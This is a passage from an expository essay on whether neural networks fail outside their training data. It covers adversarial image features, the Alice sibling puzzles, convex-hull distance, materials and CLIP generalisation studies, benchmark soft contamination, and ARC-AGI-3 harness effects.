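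The drift can do harm when nobody has planned for it. The X-ray network would tend to classify patients as healthy when their scans came from an unfamiliar machine, regardless of their condition, and averaging over more scans would not cancel the error. Some models that predict material properties also err mostly in one direction on compounds of hydrogen and oxygen.

The tendency did not hold for adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to mislead a network, and Kang and colleagues do not claim to know exactly when it does hold. It also describes whole sets of inputs, so a classifier can still confidently give one aeroplane the wrong label. The only text model in the study was a small one that classified reviews, and a chatbot may behave differently. Still, the results for the networks they studied fit the weak version of the coverage argument, in which being out of distribution is a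 matter of degree, much better than the idea that anything outside the data is noise.

### Image changes that look like noise

For years, adversarial images seemed to be a good example of noise in the second sense. A change too small for people to notice makes a classifier label a picture of a dog as a cat. The picture still shows a dog, so the change appears to contain no information, and researchers often attributed the mistake to statistical accidents in the training data or to the peculiar geometry of images with thousands of pixels.

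Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the changes are uninformative. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered it imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat", and stored it under that label. They did this to every training photograph, picking a different class from the original each time, and so produced a data set that looks mislabelled throughout. They then trained a new classifier on this data set and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

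There were two versions. In one, the researchers chose each photograph's new class at random. In the other they followed a fixed scheme, so that every dog became a "cat", every cat perhaps a "frog", and so on. The table shows the new classifiers' accuracy on the normal photographs, for CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, and for a restricted version of the larger collection ImageNet:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
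|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels from a fixed scheme | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A classifier that had learned only from what people can see would score about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 after training with random labels. With the fixed scheme it would score close to zero, because it would call every normal dog a cat. The actual scores were far higher, so the invisible changes must have contained patterns that also occur in normal photographs and help to identify what they show. The random version may overstate this a little, since some visible information can leak into the altered images, but in the fixed version visible information would lead the classifier to the wrong label.

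Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns useful but non-robust features. For pictures of dogs (y = +1) and cats (y = −1), a feature f(x) is any number computed from the picture x, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the small change to each picture that lowers y · f(x) the most.

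A made-up example shows why a classifier would rely on features that are not robust. Suppose the average of y · f(x) is 0.2 for a feature f. If the values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a classifier using this feature alone gets about 58 per cent of the pictures right, which is hardly better than guessing. A classifier that adds up 100 independent features of this kind gets about 98 per cent right. Suppose an invisible change can shift every one of these features by 0.5 in the wrong direction. The average falls from 0.2 to −0.3, and the same classifier gets nearly every picture wrong. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it does not penalize the use of these features.

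This account also explains why an image altered to fool one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data pick up similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabelled photographs. The kinds that learned most from these photographs were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial images.

Not every adversarial image works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not use such features and from which a new classifier cannot learn anything general. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network packs more features into its representation than it has dimensions, so that the features interfere with one another. A rival account still has to explain how a classifier trained on apparently wrong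 labels could do so well on normal photographs.

People may be able to detect some of these features, too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer would give. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label well above chance. A supporter could take this as a sign that people might learn to describe more of what networks respond to. But nobody could have described these features so far, and they still carried information, so the premise that whatever nobody can describe is noise is false for image classifiers. Text may contain fewer patterns of this kind, since people choose every word but not every pixel, though that is a guess that a similar relabelling experiment would have to test.

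### The Alice in Wonderland puzzles

The opposite can also happen, where people can describe a problem completely but the model may respond to details that make no difference. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) gave language models a puzzle that states how many brothers and sisters a girl called Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is always the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is also his sister. The number of brothers is irrelevant, so it is noise in the second sense.

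The journal version of the study, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), has results for dozens of models. GPT-4 answered each variant 60 times. It almost never gave the right answer, five, when Alice had four sisters and one brother, but it was almost always right when she had four brothers and one sister. Averaged over four variants, GPT-4o scored 59 per cent, Claude 3 Opus 51 per cent and GPT-4 48 per cent. Most other models scored below 40 per cent, and many never answered correctly.

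Nezhurina and colleagues checked whether the models lacked some basic skill. They kept the description of the family and asked easier questions, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. Models that had failed the original puzzle did well on these, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The number of girls is also the answer to the original question, so the arithmetic can't have been the obstacle.

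The errors weren't random either. On the variants with low scores, the most common answer was the number of sisters in the prompt, which leaves out Alice, so taking the most common of many answers would have given the same wrong answer. Weaker models gave a wider range of wrong numbers, and their errors look more like noise in the third sense.

Later models did better on the original puzzle, but not always on closely related ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the puzzle became public, solved nearly all the variants, even when Bob replaced Alice, but its accuracy dropped sharply on a version about both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original puzzle was in the training data. To show that this could produce the same result, they fine-tuned a small Llama model on examples of the puzzle. It went from almost no correct answers to nearly all correct on most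 variants, and it also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it still failed on the version with both.

For reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the researchers used less exposed versions. One replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends and specifies that everyone is friends with everyone else in the group and with nobody outside it. The table compares the average scores on this version with scores on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems:

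| Model | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| Llama 70B, trained on R1's reasoning | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's reasoning | 94.3% | 0.3% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |

Reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones, but their scores still varied widely between variants. The largest ordinary models averaged well below 20 per cent across this and two harder versions. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were the most stable, averaging above 70 per cent. Even o1-preview, which was almost perfect on one of the harder versions, answered less than 60 per cent correctly on one variant of a puzzle about colleagues and more than 80 per cent on another, although the two differed only in a single number.

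These results have two limits. The study describes its variants as differing only in their numbers, but in the original puzzle the order of the brothers and sisters also changes between some of them. Neither change affects how the puzzle is solved, so the swings are still failures, but their cause is less clear. More importantly, the study appeared in January 2026 and tested only models from 2025 or earlier. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview suggests that leading models in 2026 may handle puzzles this simple without much trouble. In their survey of the field, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) conclude more generally that significant failures persist even in seemingly simple scenarios.

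### Changes that should make no difference

Other kinds of irrelevant change have had similar effects. According to *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* (2025), GPT-4o lost 25 percentage points of accuracy when the type of problem changed but its content did not, though its average loss over three kinds of change was 6 points. A small Qwen model was far less stable, and its score on a standard multiple-choice test could rise from 60 to 89 or fall from 89 to 36 when only the length of the answer options changed.

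*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* constructs an extreme case. The researchers put the same questions under two different formatting tags, neither of which contained information about the answers, and reinforcement learning with either tag drove performance with the other to zero. They stress that their setup is deliberately simple and may not resemble failures that arise naturally, so it shows that training can produce this kind of failure but not how often it does.

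Whether people can describe a feature therefore doesn't determine whether it affects a model's output. The patterns in the altered photographs had no description but helped a classifier to recognise dogs. The number of Alice's brothers is easy to describe and should have had no effect on the answer, but it belonged to a set of details that could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

A supporter could save the premise by redefining noise as whatever a model cannot use. No counterexample could then refute the premise, but it would no longer be about description. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with an unfamiliar request could not tell from the wording whether the request was covered, and would have to examine the model's behaviour or internal representations.

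## Whether a line can be drawn by distance from the training data

The number −3 clearly lies outside a training set of positive numbers. The position of an image or a text is less obvious, but a computer turns each into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. In principle, one could measure where a new input lies relative to the training points and expect the model to do poorly if it lies outside them, but supporters of the coverage argument hold that no such measurement works.

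### The convex hull

The best-known proposal uses the convex hull. A point x is in the hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1.

For numbers on a line, the hull runs from the smallest to the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Under this proposal, a model interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it, and we should trust it only when it interpolates.

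Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that this can't be right, because new inputs almost never fall inside the hull once there are more than about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem about points that come at random from a ball in d dimensions. In their statement of it, as d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of N earlier points if N is greater than

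2^(d/2) / d,

and almost certainly falls outside if N is smaller. For d = 100 the threshold is 2⁵⁰ / 100, or about 1.1 × 10¹³ points. Even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

The true requirement is far higher. The original theorem, proved by Bárány and Füredi in 1988, concerns whether any of the N points lies inside the hull of the others, which can happen long before a new point is likely to land inside the hull. A new point is likely to land inside only when the hull fills most of the ball. According to *Random volumes in d-dimensional polytopes* (2020), Pivovarov showed that this takes roughly d^(d/2) points, which is 10¹⁰⁰ for d = 100. A cube needs fewer points than a ball, though still exponentially many.

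A rough calculation shows why the ball is so hard to fill. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, half of the volume is more than 0.993 from the centre, so a typical new point lies almost at the surface. The hull can enclose that point only if some training point reaches at least as far in the same direction. Measured along any given direction, a random training point is usually within about 0.2 of the centre, and the chance that it reaches 0.993 is less than one in 10⁹⁰.

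Real images are not random points in a ball, but Balestriero and colleagues found much the same with them. They also tested the idea that the hull works better in the representation a trained network computes. Their network turned each image into 512 numbers, of which they picked 10, 20 or 30 at random. The table shows the percentage of test images inside the hull of the training images:

| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
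|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 90 | 26 | 1 |

Adding more numbers can only lower these percentages, so with all 512 hardly any test image would be inside the hull. Networks still classify such images well, so being outside the hull can't be what makes a model fail. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor indicator of performance. Supporters of the coverage argument can fairly cite that conclusion, but it doesn't show that every other measure of distance is equally poor.

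### Inside in one representation, outside in another

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that earlier researchers had looked for the hull in the wrong space. For example, suppose the training data contain only two compass directions, north at 0 degrees and east at 90. North-east, at 45 degrees, is halfway between them and so inside their hull. If we instead describe each direction by a point on a circle, north is (0, 1), east is (1, 0) and north-east is about (0.71, 0.71). The hull is then the straight line between the two training points, which passes through (0.5, 0.5), and north-east lies outside it.

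The layers of a network can bend simple variation in the same way. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and examined the last layer before the output, which represents each image by 128 numbers. He then trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress those numbers to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and reconstruct the original 128 from them. If the first network classifies equally well from the reconstruction, the compressed version has kept the information needed for classification. Eight numbers were enough, and sometimes four were. In this smaller space nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training images, although most would lie outside it in the 128-number layer. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both accounts are probably right, and that most predictions are close to interpolation in the lower-dimensional space and extrapolation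 by the hull test in the larger one.

Hull membership is useful as a test only when a fair number of images fall on each side. With a bottleneck of 16 numbers, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the two groups. Distance to the nearest training image predicted correct answers better than hull membership did. Images inside the hull but far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified, while images just outside it but close to a training image were usually classified correctly. Distance also predicted accuracy in the 128-number layer, and more strongly for the better networks. The results were less consistent for simple networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly.

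Two inputs can also be considered close if training on one would change the network's answer to the other. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) records how a small change to each of the network's weights would change its output for each input, and treats inputs with similar records as close. In a network trained on the digits 0 to 4, those digits formed separate clusters, but the digits 5 to 9 remained mixed together. Even 7, which looks much like 1, had no cluster of its own. The more similar the training and test data were by this measure, the higher the accuracy.

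These experiments used small networks and simple images, so they provide little evidence about how well any particular distance would work for a chatbot. But they show that a measure can be informative without providing a boundary, and that its value depends on the representation.

### Choosing a representation

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) describes a case in which a change of representation leaves nothing outside the training data. The case uses data from a sine wave and a degree-nine polynomial that approximates it. Between −π and π the two differ by less than 0.01, so examples from that range hardly distinguish them. But at x = 10, the sine is −0.54 and the polynomial is about 1,448.

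Now suppose the model receives sin x and cos x instead of x. Both repeat every 2π, so x = 10 gives the model the same input as x = 10 − 4π, or about −2.57, which is well inside the training range. If the data came from the sine wave, the model can answer correctly for any x. If they came from the polynomial, its answer at 10 will be wrong by more than 1,400, even though the input closely resembles those it was trained on.

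The training data can't determine which curve is correct, so the modeller has to decide by choosing a representation and a type of model. The paper lists three conditions that must all hold: the representation suits the process behind the data, the model can express the rule in that representation, and the training examples cover it well enough. If the representation is badly chosen, distance from the training data may be useless as a warning.

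The coverage argument also depends on the choice to represent tasks by their ordinary descriptions. Two tasks with similar descriptions in English can be far apart for the model. For example, GPT-4 was far worse at decoding a shift cipher with a shift of 2 than one with a shift of 3, although the two instructions differ by a single word.

One can also draw a hull around whole sources of data instead of single inputs, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) does. If P₁, …, P_m are the training distributions and R is a model's expected loss, then the loss on any mixture of them is

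R(λ₁P₁ + … + λ_m P_m) = λ₁R(P₁) + … + λ_m R(P_m),

which can never exceed the loss on the worst of them. A model that misreads 2 per cent of X-rays from one hospital and 6 per cent from another will misread between 2 and 6 per cent of any mixture of the two. A third hospital may lie outside the hull. To prepare for that, the paper allows some negative weights, which continue the trend from the easier source past the harder one. In the example, 1.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 gives 8 per cent. Training then favours models with similar losses on all the sources, so that the trend is nearly flat.

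Unlike the hull of inputs, this line comes with a guarantee. To rely on that guarantee, one has to know that the cases in use are a mixture of the training sources. That may be true of a chatbot that answers the same kinds of question in new proportions, but there is little reason to think that a month of running a company is a mixture of news reports, textbooks and forum posts.

### Leaving out a chemical element

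The most thorough comparison of human and model-based ideas of novelty comes from materials science. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the formation energy of crystals, which measures how stable a compound is relative to its elements. In each of more than 700 tasks, they removed one group of materials from the training data and tested the models on that group. A group might be every material containing a particular element, every material with an element from one row or column of the periodic table, or every crystal with a certain symmetry. The data came from three databases, ranging in size from 76,000 to about a million entries.

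They scored predictions with R², which compares the model's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

A perfect model scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. On one of the databases, a graph network, which represents a crystal as atoms connected by bonds, scored above 0.95 for 85 per cent of the left-out elements. Boosted trees, a much simpler method that combines many small decision rules, did so for 68 per cent. The graph network did even better on new symmetries, scoring above 0.95 on every left-out space group, the finest of the symmetry categories.

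A never-seen element is a less severe test than a chemist might expect, because most of these models represent an element by properties such as its row, column and electronegativity, which usually place a new element among familiar ones. Very little data can be enough if the representation is suitable. On a dataset of about 1,200 structures made from only six neighbouring metals, chromium to copper, boosted trees scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on whichever metal was left out of training, compared with 0.93 on an ordinary random test.

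The one language model in the study took written descriptions of the crystals as input. It did well on random tests but was the worst model on most of the left-out elements. Li and colleagues suggest that it treats each element's symbol as an arbitrary token, so nothing in its input indicates that an unseen element resembles its neighbours. A larger model trained on chemistry textbooks might well have learned the resemblance, but describing the crystals in understandable words was not enough for this one.

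All the models did poorly on compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. They all overestimated the energies of the hydrogen and fluorine compounds, and the three deep-learning models also tended to overestimate those of the oxygen compounds. The graph network's predictions still correlated with the true values at 0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen, so it could rank the compounds fairly well, and a simple correction could remove much of the error, given correct values for a few of them.

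To explain why some elements are easy and others hard, Li and colleagues distinguish two senses of OOD. A test set is statistically OOD if some attribute is distributed differently than in the training set, as in all 700 tasks. It is representationally OOD if it lies outside the region the training data occupy in the model's representation. They mapped each representation onto two dimensions and measured how densely the training materials surrounded each test material.

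When a model was trained without magnesium compounds, 76 per cent of those compounds still lay in regions that the training data covered well, and predictions for the other 24 per cent were much worse. When oxygen compounds were left out instead, 87 per cent of them lay outside the well-covered regions, with an R² close to 0, while the few inside had an R² above 0.9. Of the materials with five or more elements, which other researchers had used to demonstrate an impressive new ability, 92 per cent lay inside the well-covered regions for a model trained only on materials with fewer elements.

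More training data helped only in the well-covered cases. Errors on materials with five or more elements fell steadily as the training set grew. For fluorine, going from 100 to 100,000 training materials made poor predictions worse. For hydrogen, on the largest database, the average error grew fivefold as the training set went from 10,000 to a million materials. With little data, the errors on hydrogen compounds centred on zero. With more data they shifted towards overestimates, apparently because the model had fitted more closely to a chemistry that hydrogen doesn't share. Collecting more data, as is usually advised, can therefore make predictions worse if the new data are all the same kind as the old.

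The method is not precise enough to judge single materials, because density and error were only loosely related and Li and colleagues chose the cut-off themselves. Flat maps can also mislead. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and found that eight common mapping methods made many of them look surrounded by other corners. Li and colleagues used a different mapping method and measured density instead of the hull, so this finding doesn't refute their results. The large differences in accuracy between covered and uncovered materials suggest that their maps captured something real.

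### Drawings and photographs

Models trained on most of the internet pose a harder problem because it is difficult to know what to leave out of the training data. CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model, learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images and classifies a picture by finding the caption that fits best. Older classifiers trained on ImageNet, mostly on photographs, and did badly on drawings of the same objects, while CLIP did very well. The internet is full of drawings, so CLIP had probably trained on many of them, but many researchers credited its success to an unusual ability to go beyond its training data.

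Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP generalizes well because its training data contains close matches to the test images. Similarity did matter, since a version of CLIP correctly classified 35 per cent of test sketches that had no close counterpart in training and up to 69 per cent of those that had a near-copy. The researchers then removed every training image that was more similar to a test sketch than that sketch's closest match in ImageNet, which took out 8.3 million of 201 million images. After retraining, accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. They estimated that a model trained on ImageNet alone, and equally accurate on photographs, would have scored about 14 per cent.

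A year later, much the same team removed the drawings altogether. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled thousands of images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous cases. They trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest, and built a training set of 57 million almost all natural images. They then trained one CLIP model on this set and another on the same number of random images from the full collection. The two models were about equally accurate on photographs, but on most sets of renditions the model trained without renditions was only about 0.4 times as accurate as the other.

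After the researchers also cleaned the test sets, its average accuracy on renditions was 17.8 per cent, against 39.6 per cent for the model trained on random images. Replacing 13 million of its natural images with renditions raised the 17.8 per cent to 40.8 per cent and hardly affected its accuracy on photographs. The ratio stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not close the gap.

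Both results can be true because the two studies removed different things. The 2023 study removed dog sketches that resembled those in the test set, but left sketches of many other things. Even after the team pruned the collection for six test sets at once, renditions still made up at least 6.4 per cent of it, or around 11 million images. The model could learn from photographs what a dog looks like and from other sketches how a line drawing represents an object. A model trained without any renditions had little opportunity to learn about drawings.

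Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this explanation more directly by training smaller CLIP models on controlled mixtures. The test was always on sketches of the same classes of object:

| Images in training | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
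| The same, plus sketches of some other possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles, such as clip art and paintings, made the model much more accurate on sketches. Adding sketches of some of the test classes did not help further. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to assume that any sketch must belong to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. When they used sketches of unrelated objects instead, this shortcut no longer helped and accuracy rose. They think this kind of recombination could be the main reason the 2023 model did so well, though they don't claim to have ruled out other explanations.

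The same paper gives a reason not to judge reliability by a single measure of closeness. One style in the data, quickdraw, consists of very crude doodles. A model trained on doodles of some classes correctly classified 50.7 per cent of new doodles from those classes, but only 1.7 per cent from other classes. In its final representation, doodles formed a group apart from the other images. The researchers changed the training captions so that this separation largely disappeared, but accuracy on the other classes was still only 0.7 per cent. The model's earlier layers still processed doodles differently from other images. Two images can therefore be close together in the representation that people usually measure even though the model lacks a shared method for recognising them.

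### A matter of degree

The coverage argument's geometric claim is correct about the convex hull. Nearly all inputs fall outside the hull in the spaces where researchers can easily compute it, and in the compressed spaces where nearly all inputs fall inside, membership predicts little. The stronger claim, that no measurement separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, is false for the image and materials models. Distance to the nearest training image, density in a learned representation and similarity to the training captions' images all tracked accuracy to some extent. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) also found that CLIP, after fine-tuning on ImageNet, lost accuracy on data sets that scored as more distant from ImageNet.

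None of these measures has a natural cut-off, and all of them require access to the training data, the network's internal representations or both. Users of commercial chatbots usually have neither. Text also has no agreed equivalent of the distance between two images. Candidates include the probability a model assigns to a passage and the presence of a semantic duplicate, which is a training example that is worded differently but would be enough to solve the task. Each still needs testing against actual failures.

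A description is a poor substitute for such measurements. Fluorine and chlorine are neighbours in the same column of the periodic table, and "a compound of an element missing from the training data" fits both. The graph network in the materials study scored above 0.96 on chlorine compounds, but on fluorine compounds it did worse than always guessing the average.

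## What success on new problems shows

A language model's success on a problem that was meant to be new is harder to interpret than a failure such as the one on fluorine compounds, where the researchers knew what they had left out of the training data. The model may have generalised from different problems, or its training data may have contained much the same problem, worded differently.

A test score alone can't separate the two. Let c be the share of test problems that have a close counterpart in the training data, a the model's accuracy on those problems and b its accuracy on the rest. The score is then

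c · a + (1 − c) · b.

If c is 0.76, a model that solves every problem with a counterpart and no others scores 76 per cent, the same as a model that solves 76 per cent of each kind. Distinguishing these models requires sorting the problems by whether they have a counterpart and scoring each group separately. If every problem has a counterpart, the test provides no information about b.

The most direct check is to remove the test problems' counterparts from the training data and retrain the model. Researchers did this with images in the CLIP studies, but it is too expensive for the largest language models. For those models, researchers can instead search the training data for counterparts, or choose problems whose solutions did not exist when the developers collected the data.

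### The same problem in other words

Developers try to remove test questions from training data, mostly by searching for matching strings of characters. Such a search would miss semantic duplicates, which are worded differently from a test problem even though learning to solve one is enough to solve the test problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for these duplicates, and they call training on them soft contamination.

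One example comes from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The task is to write a function that turns a list containing other lists into one plain list. The training data included a function that does this, with comments explaining its input and output. The two programs share little text, because MBPP's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists and the other function calls itself on each inner list. A programmer who had learned either one could still do the exercise.

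Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They used a 1 per cent sample of the pretraining text and all the data from later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test problem, they retrieved the passages with the most similar representations and used a language model to judge whether these were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76 per cent of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions.

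They then applied the filters that several developers have described. The most effective single filter, which matches strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates. Together, the filters removed 11 per cent of these and 0.6 per cent of the MBPP duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider their prevalence figures lower bounds, since they searched only part of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. But the judge also made mistakes in the other direction, accepting up to 5.5 per cent of pairs that people had labelled as different. If it examined 100 unrelated passages for one problem and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be

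1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.997.

A stronger model therefore checked every pair that the first model accepted, and the 76 per cent figure for CodeForces depends heavily on that second check. For 28 per cent of the problems, the single most similar passage was a duplicate, so 28 per cent is a safer minimum. The MBPP result is more reliable, because about 40 per cent of the closely matching passages were duplicates.

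### What a model learns from duplicates

A duplicate in the training data matters only if the model learns something from it. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, and tested it on the other half. They also tested it on True Detective, a collection of mysteries, to see whether any improvement extended beyond MuSR.

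| Fine-tuning data | Held-out MuSR problems | True Detective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies of the other half | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Semantic duplicates of the other half | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| Similar passages that were not duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% |

Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on the held-out problems, which had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data, and by the same amount on problems that had duplicates. The model had evidently learned how to do this kind of problem, not just memorised particular answers. Spiesberger and colleagues call such an improvement shallow generalisation if it extends to the rest of a test but not to related tests.

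In a more realistic experiment, they mixed duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data. They had estimated from MBPP that, for any given test problem, about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates. They therefore made four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR problems and mixed these 500 with 9,500 ordinary examples. Olmo 3 and two Qwen models fine-tuned on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the held-out problems than versions fine-tuned only on ordinary examples.

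The "natural rate" of duplicates in this experiment is natural only for a single problem. The fine-tuning data included duplicates of 125 problems at once, so one test accounted for 5 per cent of it. The rate also came from a different test, MBPP, because the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's own data. Part of Olmo 3's gain arose because the comparison model got worse late in training. The experiment is good evidence that a modest number of disguised examples can raise a score, but it doesn't measure how many points of any published score come from them.

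The evidence that the gains stay within one test is weaker still. Before fine-tuning, Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent on True Detective, where random guessing would give about 24, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The comparison for a set of logic puzzles was with science questions, which have little in common with them. When the tests compared were similar, the gains did carry over. After Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on duplicates of MBPP, its accuracy on HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, rose from 55 to 67 per cent.

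Both sides of the coverage dispute can cite these results. A critic can say that a high score on an apparently new test may come from training on problems that differ only superficially from those in the test. A supporter can answer that a few hundred examples were enough to cover a whole kind of problem, including cases with no duplicate among those examples. They agree about the MuSR problems but disagree about how many real-world problems are as close to the training data as one half of MuSR is to the other.

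### Games without instructions

Test designers can make hidden overlap less likely by inventing problems unlike any in circulation. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. A player has to find out what the actions do by trying them, guess the aim and plan how to achieve it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with about 500 members of the public. These tests established that people can solve all the games, and measured how many actions they need. The score depends on both completing the levels and the number of actions taken.

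When the test was released, no leading model scored above 0.5 per cent, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in the April revision of ARC Prize's paper on the test. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the Standard harness, the figure comparable with the earlier scores.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and between moves it preserves only the notes that a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing long tasks. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. The difference was very large for Astra:

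| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter at the lowest setting than under the Standard harness at the highest. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9 per cent that Astra scored with the adapter to the 7.8 per cent that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored under the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had already reported in July 2026 that retaining the reasoning and condensing long records tripled Sol's score.

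In the latest result, from November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported this as the first perfect score, and also reported users' complaints that the model fails elsewhere. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, this result also required a provider adapter, so the gain is 0.1 points over Astra's 99.9 per cent rather than 37 points over the 62.7 per cent.

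Changing the harness doesn't change what a model learned in training, so Astra must have had most of the ability these games require even in the runs where it scored below 20 per cent. Similarly, GPT-5.4 could solve the Brainfuck problems once it had an interpreter. The Standard harness may also be somewhat unfamiliar to Astra, if OpenAI trained it mainly with its reasoning preserved, but this is a guess.

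According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote itself compact notes, in a shorthand it made up for each game, that recorded where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. With the adapter, at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of the levels. In effect, it turned a game with hidden rules into one with stated rules and then followed them. This supports a modest form of the coverage argument, that a model can handle an unfamiliar situation once someone, possibly the model itself, has described it well.

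It is less certain how unfamiliar the games were. Astra's scores come from a set that ARC Prize keeps off the public site, but other games in the same format are public, and a developer could generate thousands more for practice. Nobody outside the companies can check whether any did. The competition that ARC Prize ran alongside the leaderboard shows how much developers can achieve by working on a known format. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent with a program that anyone can run offline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries in general as efficient, purpose-built methods developed under strict limits on computing power.

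The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in half a year therefore has at least two possible causes: better general ability and more practice at this type of game. ARC Prize regards Astra's results as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model is generally intelligent. ARC Prize notes that the games, unlike most of the world, have a narrow format, fixed mechanics and definite goals.

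### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem in mathematics protects better against hidden overlap, because no training text contains its solution. But the problem itself can be described completely, often in one sentence, and may appear in hundreds of papers.

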